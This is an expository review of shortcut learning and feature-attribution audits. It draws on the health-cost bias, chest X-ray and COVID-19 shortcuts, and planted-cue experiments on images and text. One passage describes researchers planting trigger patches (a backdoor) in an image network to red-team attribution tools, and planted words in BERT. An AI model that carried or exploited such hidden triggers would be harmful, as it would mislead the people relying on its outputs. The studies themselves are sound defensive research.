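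When cost is used to measure need, even an accurate prediction underestimates how ill Black patients are, because they cost \$1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination, and a lack of trust in doctors. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

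The model would probably have passed an audit of its variables, because its inputs (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs) were all sensible predictors of future costs. Testing it elsewhere would not have helped, because the bias was national. The manufacturer found the same bias when it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the fault by comparing the scores with a second outcome, illness, which the model was not built to predict.

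They then trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, on different labels. The results are for the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
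| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Someone who checked only how well the models found expensive patients would have chosen the one trained on costs. The patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for less of the cost and more of the illness, and the share of them who were Black was nearly twice as high. That model's label is also imperfect, because people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed conditions. The same disparity appeared in blood-pressure readings and laboratory results, which matters because these depend less on a doctor's diagnosis.

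Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to repair the model. They kept the input variables and replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. Under the original label, Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors who saw the original scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

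## Shortcuts that audits have exposed in real models

Researchers found the faults in the sepsis and health-cost models without using feature attribution. Image and text models are a better test of what attribution methods add, because their shortcuts may be a few pixels or words that nobody would think to check. The best-documented cases date from 2016 to 2024, and most involve models that researchers built to study the problem.

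### Snow behind the wolves, and words in message headers

In the most famous example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose its 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then explained its predictions with LIME, the method their paper introduced, which fits a simple model to predictions on altered copies of a case. The explanation highlighted the snow behind the animal.

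"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether people would notice that a classifier had been trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. After they saw explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment suggests that explanations help people recognise a planted cue that is easy to name. It did not measure how often LIME would find a shortcut that nobody had planted. It also had no comparison group, so some students might have spotted the snow just by looking again.

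The same paper includes an example of a flaw that nobody planted. A classifier used word counts to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in a standard collection from internet discussion groups. It classified 94.0% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

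Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier labelled only 57.3% of them correctly. A second version, trained after they removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on the web pages. The flaw was easy to find with an explanation because every variable was a word that a reader could judge. Even so, other researchers had published classifiers with the same flaw without realising it.

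### Networks that recognise the hospital

In an X-ray, the cue a model relies on is not a named variable. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A neural network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

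The first figure was inflated. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases from the two sources, and the NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each source separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than either, so most of the apparent drop arose because telling the hospitals apart raised the network's score on the pooled test.

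Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side. But the token wasn't necessary. When they divided 100 NIH images into 49 squares each, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. These results concern the second network, so they show that cues to the hospital were available, but not that the pneumonia network used them.

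The evidence that the model used the shortcut came from changing the training data. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC on held-out images from both sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
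| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network scored much higher on images from the hospitals it was trained on when the hospital an image came from helped predict whether the patient had pneumonia. The drop in Indiana, from 0.732 to 0.641, is less certain, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap.

A model can learn a shortcut even when it is trained and tested at one hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues found out how by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Heat maps are poorly suited to finding a difference that affects the whole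 image.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays at Mount Sinai, 3% of them with a fracture. Their model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Models trained on the same images could identify the scanner almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predict whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

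Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set by pairing each fracture image with a similar image that had no fracture. They used no attribution method and no second hospital. Suppose an emergency scanner took 1,000 images with 60 fractures, and a clinic scanner took 1,000 with 10. A model that recognises only the scanner has an AUC of 0.69. If the auditor keeps all 70 fracture images and adds 60 fracture-free images from the emergency scanner and 10 from the clinic scanner, its AUC drops to 0.5. A model that detects fractures should still do well.

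When Badgeley and colleagues matched the test images on age and sex, the AUC was still 0.76, which might have reassured an auditor who stopped there. Matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls as well reduced it to 0.67. Adding hospital variables to the matching, such as the scanner and the department, reduced it to 0.52, no better than guessing.

This model may have had little chance of detecting fractures. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers, and trained only a logistic regression on those. The ten numbers captured the largest differences between images, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. The researchers chose this simple method because they needed to train many models quickly. When they applied the same kind of matching to the results of a stronger Australian model, its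 AUC stayed at 0.99. That model used higher-resolution images cropped to the hip joint and was trained on more fractures, but its data also had fewer variables to match on.

Auditing tabular data for the same fault is easier. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which, for 68% of the laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. The researchers could compare the two because they were separate variables. In an X-ray, evidence of the scanner and evidence of the fracture are mixed in the same pixels, so Badgeley and colleagues had to match patients instead.

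### COVID-19 models and their separate sources

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported that their models could accurately detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that the training data often came from one source for infected patients and another for everyone else, so a model could use any difference between the sources to predict the label. They rebuilt a typical model using 112,120 NIH images and 408 from an online collection of COVID-19 cases. They also trained models on a second data set, from the Valencia region of Spain, where the positive and negative images came from more similar sources.

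DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs above 0.99 when they tested the models on held-out images from the data set used for training. On the data set the models had not been trained on, the AUC was 0.76 for models trained on one data set and 0.70 for models trained on the other. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling probably did not cause it.

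Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, image edges and shoulders. To test whether the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative image, but only fell from 99.995% to 98.8% for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by more than 600, but the predicted probability stayed below 1%. These edits show that the markers and shoulders affected the output for those images, but not how many diagnoses depended on them.

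DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The altered images usually fooled the classifiers. But the generative networks had changed the lungs as well as the markers, so this result doesn't show how much of the effect came from signs of disease and how much from the shortcut.

A drop in accuracy on data from another source can understate a model's reliance on shortcuts, because some shortcuts work in both places. The position of the patient differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both data sets, so a model could use it and still do well on the external test. The direction of the X-ray beam differed in opposite ways, so a model that had learned this cue in one data set would do worse in the other. In Valencia, 58% of images in the COVID-19 collection and 5% of the others were taken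 from front to back, compared with 26% and 40% in the first data set.

### Models trained without labels

Many developers now build on a large network that someone else trained without labels for their task, and a shortcut in that network can pass into every model built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested this with PubMedCLIP, which learned from medical images and their captions. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of it, using NIH images and the same online collection that DeGrave and colleagues used. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall but only 75.2% on images from the online collection. It wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 images of uninfected patients in that collection (40%), but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

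PubMedCLIP represents each image as a list of numbers, and images with similar lists count as similar. Kauffmann and colleagues traced this similarity back to pairs of image regions. Much of the similarity between COVID-19 X-rays came from text printed on both images. The researchers could produce this explanation without knowing where each image came from or what the classifier was for.

The researchers tested reliance on text more directly in CLIP, the general-purpose network from which PubMedCLIP was developed. CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers inserted a logo into every truck photograph, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy with the logos returned to 85.0%. This recovery is good evidence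 that the explanation had identified a real cause, although the original loss was small.

Kauffmann and colleagues' most useful case for an auditor is a detector of manufacturing defects, which scores a product photograph by its distance from photographs of good products. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.92. The explanation mostly highlighted the actual defects, but part of the distance came from very fine detail in the background. This suggested a test that few people would otherwise think of, so they replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with software that smooths out fine detail. The picture quality improved, but the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before they reached the detector raised the F1 score with the new software to 0.93.

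*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every anomaly detection model it studied was sometimes right for the wrong reason. It predates the work that Kauffmann and colleagues describe as the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning.

### What raised the alarm first

| Model | First sign of a problem | What the explanation added |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | An explanation of one prediction | The names of the misleading words |
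| Pneumonia | Lower accuracy on other hospitals' images | Places in the image that identify the hospital |
| Hip fracture | Experience with the pneumonia networks | Nothing, since the researchers used none |
| COVID-19 | Knowledge of the data sources, then lower accuracy elsewhere | Markers and shoulders to edit in a test |
| COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP | Uneven accuracy between data sources | Printed text as a likely cause |
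| Manufacturing defects | An explanation | The idea of changing the resizing software |

The papers may present their findings in a tidier order than the one in which the researchers made them. For the COVID-19 models, Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team first saw accuracy drop on new data and then looked for the shortcuts. So in the medical cases, explanations mostly helped people who already suspected a problem. Explanations still matter for repair, because a drop in accuracy does not show a developer what to remove. But a team with data from only one hospital would have seen no drop to prompt the search.

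Explanations have also helped correct mistaken conclusions in drug research. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes neural networks that predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. Control calculations and explanations showed that the predictions depended largely on memorizing similar molecules, which often bind to the same proteins with similar strength. Researchers had earlier concluded from the networks' accuracy that the networks had learned how the drug and protein interact.

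### Later work on medical images

The pneumonia, hip-fracture and COVID-19 networks are now six to eight years old, but newer work finds the same weakness. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks on chest X-rays and eye scans in which a second variable, such as the patient's sex, was correlated with the diagnosis. The stronger the correlation in the training data, the more the networks relied on it. The best remedy was to show the network rare combinations of the two variables more often and also penalise it for mixing information about them.

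The first step needs at least a few examples of every combination of image source and diagnosis. The early COVID-19 data sets lacked some combinations, because a source that supplied only negative images had no positive ones to repeat. Janizek similarly told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that techniques for weaker associations fail when the association is perfect.

Better data collection can remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in several COVID-19 collections. It found both differences in COVIDx, an early public data set assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts.

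### Why these cases give no detection rate

Published cases can't establish a detection rate, the share of shortcuts in audited models that audits find, because they include only some of the shortcuts found and don't show how many exist. Suppose audits found shortcuts in ten models and all ten cases were published. The detection rate would be 83% if 12 of the audited models had one shortcut each, but 5% if 200 did. Published successes also leave out audits that raised a false alarm over a harmless variable.

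The cases also overlap. The pneumonia study and both COVID-19 studies used chest X-rays from the NIH, and the hundreds of models that DeGrave and colleagues audited were variations on one typical design. The cues found through explanations tend to be recognisable at a glance, such as a logo or a word, whereas finding the reversed colours at Mount Sinai took a manual search. To estimate a detection rate, researchers need models with known shortcuts, usually ones they planted, and comparable models without any.

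## Controlled tests of whether audits find hidden shortcuts

To plant a shortcut, researchers add a cue, such as a small printed tag, to the training images of one class before training a model. The model may not learn to use the cue, so they check whether adding it to an image changes the model's predictions. After this check, they test whether a person or a program can use explanations to tell the faulty model from one trained without the cue.

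Controlled tests need clean models as well as faulty ones, because an auditor who rejects every model will find every fault. Suppose an audit flags 40 of 50 faulty models and 30 of 50 clean ones. It detects 80% of the faulty models but also flags 60% of the clean ones, so a flag is only weak evidence of a fault.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds of explanation by planting cues in images. Their models estimated a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The researchers added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached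 puberty.

To confirm that a model used the cue, they calculated a spurious score:

$$P\big(f(x\text{ with the cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x\text{ without it}) \neq j\big)$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If a model puts 800 untagged X-rays in other classes, and pasting in the tag moves 720 of them to the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. These cutoffs exclude models that use a cue only when other evidence is weak. Such models may be common in practice and harder to catch.

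They tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of an image. They compared the resulting heat maps using structural similarity, an index of how alike two images look, which equals 1 when they are identical. They classed scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

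For a known cue, they compared the faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For an unknown cue, they compared the faulty and clean models' maps of untagged images, because an auditor who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images to look at. If those maps look alike, they don't reveal the shortcut. For false alarms, they checked whether a clean model's map of a tagged image resembled the faulty model's map or the ideal one. The results for hand X-rays follow.

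| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag known: faulty model and ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: clean model and ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| False alarm: clean and faulty models, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag unknown: faulty and clean models, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
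| Blur known: faulty model and ideal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur unknown: faulty and clean models, unblurred images | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

When the tag was in the image, all four methods highlighted it if the model used it, but they also partly highlighted it if the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the clean models' gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than the faulty models' did (0.71). An auditor who flagged a model whenever its map highlighted the tag would have flagged clean and faulty models about equally often. Results for the stripe were similar.

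None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it. Another table in the same paper reports much higher similarities, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the exact figures for blur are doubtful.

The figures for an unknown tag are hard to interpret. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for the faulty and clean models, as might be expected, since it depends little on what a network has learned. The other three methods gave maps with only weak similarity, which counts in their favor because it means the faulty model's maps look different. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that an auditor couldn't detect an unknown tag from the maps. That is reasonable in practice, because an auditor has no clean version of the model for comparison. They also don't report how similar the maps of two clean models are, and retraining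 alone might produce differences this large.

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, such as the tag, can paste it into images and count how many predictions change. The spurious score measures this directly, so the auditor doesn't need a heat map. A heat map is more useful when the cue is hard to insert or remove.

### Concepts and training examples

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) takes example images that share a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images. Its score measures how sensitive the network's output for a class is to movement in that direction.

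When Adebayo and colleagues included the tag or the stripe among the concepts, TCAV showed that the faulty models relied on it. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it detected the blur poorly. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the faulty and clean models' scores did not differ significantly, though with so few concepts the statistical test could easily have missed a difference. Either way, an auditor has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it, and each concept required 325 example images.

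Training-point ranking estimates how much the model's error on one test case would change if a particular training example had more or less weight in training. The auditor then looks at the most influential examples, which should resemble the test case in the features the model uses.

For a tagged test image, more of the faulty model's top-ranked examples also had the tag. An auditor could notice this, but only after choosing a tagged image to examine. A common quality check was misleading because it measures the share of top-ranked examples in the same class as the test image, and that share rose when the model used the cue. The rankings were also indirect, because Adebayo and colleagues computed them on a simpler model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

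### Two hundred people judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only a random group about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told: clean model | Not told: faulty model | Told: clean model | Told: faulty model |
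|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told about possible cues, all three explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the differences from the group without explanations were statistically significant. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these users did not reliably reject faulty models, because 3 is the middle of the scale and means the person is undecided. A hospital could still use a model with that rating. The training examples lowered the clean model's rating just as much, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the two models apart. Only the people who knew about possible cues and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model.

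SmoothGrad and TCAV did somewhat better than "ineffective" suggests, since uninformed users rated the faulty model a point below the clean one. But a one-point gap is weak evidence, because people who had been told about cues and saw no explanation produced a gap of the same size in the wrong direction, rating the faulty model above the clean one. The medians also don't show how many people rejected each model, so they don't give a detection rate. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field.

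### Evidence that the maps contain more than people see

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They used three cues, which were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

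| Accuracy in spotting a faulty network | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes: integrated gradients | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Flat shapes: training examples | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Flat shapes: concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% |
| 3D shapes: integrated gradients | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3D shapes: training examples | 68% | 87% | 70% |
| 3D shapes: concepts | 60% | 72% | 57% |

The classifier could often identify a faulty network from the explanation map for an image that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. For integrated gradients on the 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time on such images, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of the fault in the maps. The explanations therefore contained information about the shortcut that people could not see.

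This result is a counterexample to the idea that explanations of ordinary images contain no trace of an unknown cue. It is of limited use to an auditor, because the classifier was trained on 140 networks already labelled "faulty" or "clean", and the faulty ones all used the same cue as those in the test. An auditor who could assemble such a collection would already know the cue. A more informative test would train the classifier on networks that use the square and test it on networks that use the stripe. The networks and images were also very simple. The scores may have been near-perfect because a network that can identify one class by its cue learns less about shapes in general, which changes all its maps.

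Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier similarity measures. They made an artificial explanation from pure noise. Its maps scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, close to the 1.000 of a perfect explanation, while the team's own classifier was right only 51% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images score almost zero, so the two teams must have computed or scaled the index differently. A similarity score therefore needs to be compared with the score of a random explanation, calculated with the same software.

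### Planted words

The results for text depend even more on details of the method. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up words in film reviews and in online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest version, one word indicated the label. In another, a word indicated the label only if a second word was also present. In a third, two words were always present and their order determined the label.

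The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. On new texts containing the planted words, these networks were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data got 50%. This confirmed that the networks had learned the planted rules and that nothing else in those texts predicted the label. They then checked what share of the planted words came at the top of each explanation's ranking, looking at the top two words if the rule involved two, for example. The table shows the results for short film reviews.

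| Share of planted words at the top | BERT: one word | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, by average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

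The first two rows use the same gradients. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so each word's gradient is also a list, which the auditor has to reduce to a single score. Using the list's vector length as the score worked almost perfectly for BERT, but averaging the entries did badly, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this choice explains why another team, at about the same time, found single planted words only 12–13% of the time.

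No method in the table was best for both networks, and a method that worked with one word did not always work with two. On long film reviews, multiplying the gradient by the input found the single word every time in the LSTM, but only 35% of the words when a second word also had to be present. An auditor could first run a similar test by planting a cue of the suspected kind in a copy of the training data, then use whichever method finds it. The figures come from a single training run of each network, so small differences between methods mean little.

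The planted words were also easier to find than many real shortcuts would be, because every test text contained them and a reader would notice a nonsense word at the top of a list. Bastings and colleagues mention a more natural example, in which BERT learned to judge film reviews by phrases such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignored the rest of the text. A reader might not recognise that shortcut from a list that contained only "3", "out" and "of".

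### Which findings later tests repeat

The best-supported finding is that explanations can locate a visible cue that the researchers already know about. *Attri-Net* (2024) tested an interpretable chest X-ray model on images with a planted tag. In the model's explanation for an enlarged heart, the most important 10% of pixels included 74.7% of the tag. After the researchers guided the model away from the tag during training, the figure fell to 0.2%. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extended planted-cue tests to sound, with a classifier that used laughter to predict applause.

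Models also rely more on a cue when it is more common. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the share of dog photographs that had a planted patch. As the share rose, the network recognised fewer dogs without the patch and mistook more ships with the patch for dogs. The 2022 experiments used only models that relied strongly on a cue, so they can't show how well explanations work when reliance is weaker.

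Later work also supports the worry that attribution maps may highlight a conspicuous object whether or not the model uses it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image network, including a smiley face that made it classify almost any image as a bullfrog. They tested 16 attribution methods on images containing the planted patches, and most struggled to locate the patches better than a simple edge detector did.

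The trigger patches appeared in only one of every 3,000 training images. Someone who reviewed explanations of 1,000 random training images would have a 28% chance of seeing a trigger that rare. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that generate new images in search of a trigger.

A separate 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues supports the finding that attribution fails on cues like the blur. Adebayo and colleagues cite it as finding attribution ineffective for cues that people cannot easily see. SHAP and integrated gradients also performed poorly in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues on spurious variables. But neither study repeats the comparison between users who were told about possible cues and users who were not, which is the closest to a real audit. The main experiments also used networks designed in the 2010s, so their numbers may not carry over to current models.

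### Clinicians who see a biased model's explanation

An explanation can reveal a fault in a model and still not help the person reading it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians used written descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. A randomly selected group of 226 clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

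One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, and in one example the highlighted areas were clearly outside the lungs.

| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
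|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss. The maps correctly showed that the models were relying on the wrong part of the body, so the problem lay in how clinicians used them.

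These clinicians were treating patients rather than auditing a model, and each saw only three predictions from biased models. An auditor who looked at 200 maps in a row would be much more likely to notice that the model kept highlighting bones. The result is a strong reason to look for such faults before release instead of relying on users to catch them.

Explanations may add little even when a model is good. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. A poor explanation can also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 online participants in which people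 who saw uninformative maps became worse at predicting what an image classifier would do.

### Fraud analysts and eight kinds of Shapley value

People can become more confident in their decisions without becoming more accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, tested eight versions of Shapley values that fill in absent variables differently. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about cases such as loan applications and card payments. Each case came with a model's risk score and, except in the control condition, a bar chart of the four variables with the largest Shapley values. The order was random, and participants did not know which version they were seeing.

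No version of the explanation significantly improved people's accuracy. The best result was an odds ratio of 1.19, for a version that draws every absent variable independently. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from about 77% to 87% of the time with one, so the study doesn't rule out a useful improvement.

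Conditional Shapley values increased confidence the most, with an odds ratio of 1.58. If people felt strongly confident about 40% of their decisions without an explanation, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 51%. Two other versions had almost as large an effect, but for ordinary marginal values the ratio was only 1.11, which could easily be chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", a broader claim than these results support.

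Confidence in conditional values is worrying because they can give credit to a variable that the model never uses. In this study, the team also approximated them with a neural network for speed. The variable with the largest approximate score matched the one from a slower reference calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal values.

Standard quality scores did not predict which explanations people would find clear. Participants tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on a few variables, although designers often assume such explanations are easier to use. The participants judged individual cases and the models had no planted faults, so the study does not measure whether they would have noticed one. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers showed 83 online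 participants explanations of a discriminatory model, varying the amount of material that might win their trust without justifying it, and concluded that such material increased support for the model.

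## Searching for cues that nobody has named

An auditor can test a table of data one variable at a time. The pneumonia records had 46 named variables, each in a column that could be shuffled. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and changing any one of them has almost no effect on the model's output. A blur or a texture extends over thousands of those numbers. In text, the cue may be a turn of phrase made up entirely of ordinary words. TCAV and the method of pasting cues into images both require a named cue, so the auditor first has to search for candidates. Researchers have searched mainly in the explanations of many predictions and in the network's internal activity.

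### Sorting heat maps into groups

Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, and it is easy to miss a cue that appears in only some of the images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heat maps so that a person can inspect a few from each group. The assumption is that images with similar heat maps got their label for similar reasons. The method has five steps:

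1. Make a heat map for every image of one class. SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and passes it backwards, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. A neuron with a score of 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes them 4 and 2. The pixels' scores add up to the output.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
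3. Compute how similar each pair of heat maps is, and cluster them.
4. Estimate how many distinct groups there are.
5. Look at the images in each group and decide whether the model had a good reason for its answer.

The third and fourth steps use spectral clustering. A common version is

$$s_{ij} = e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad L = I - D^{-1}S$$

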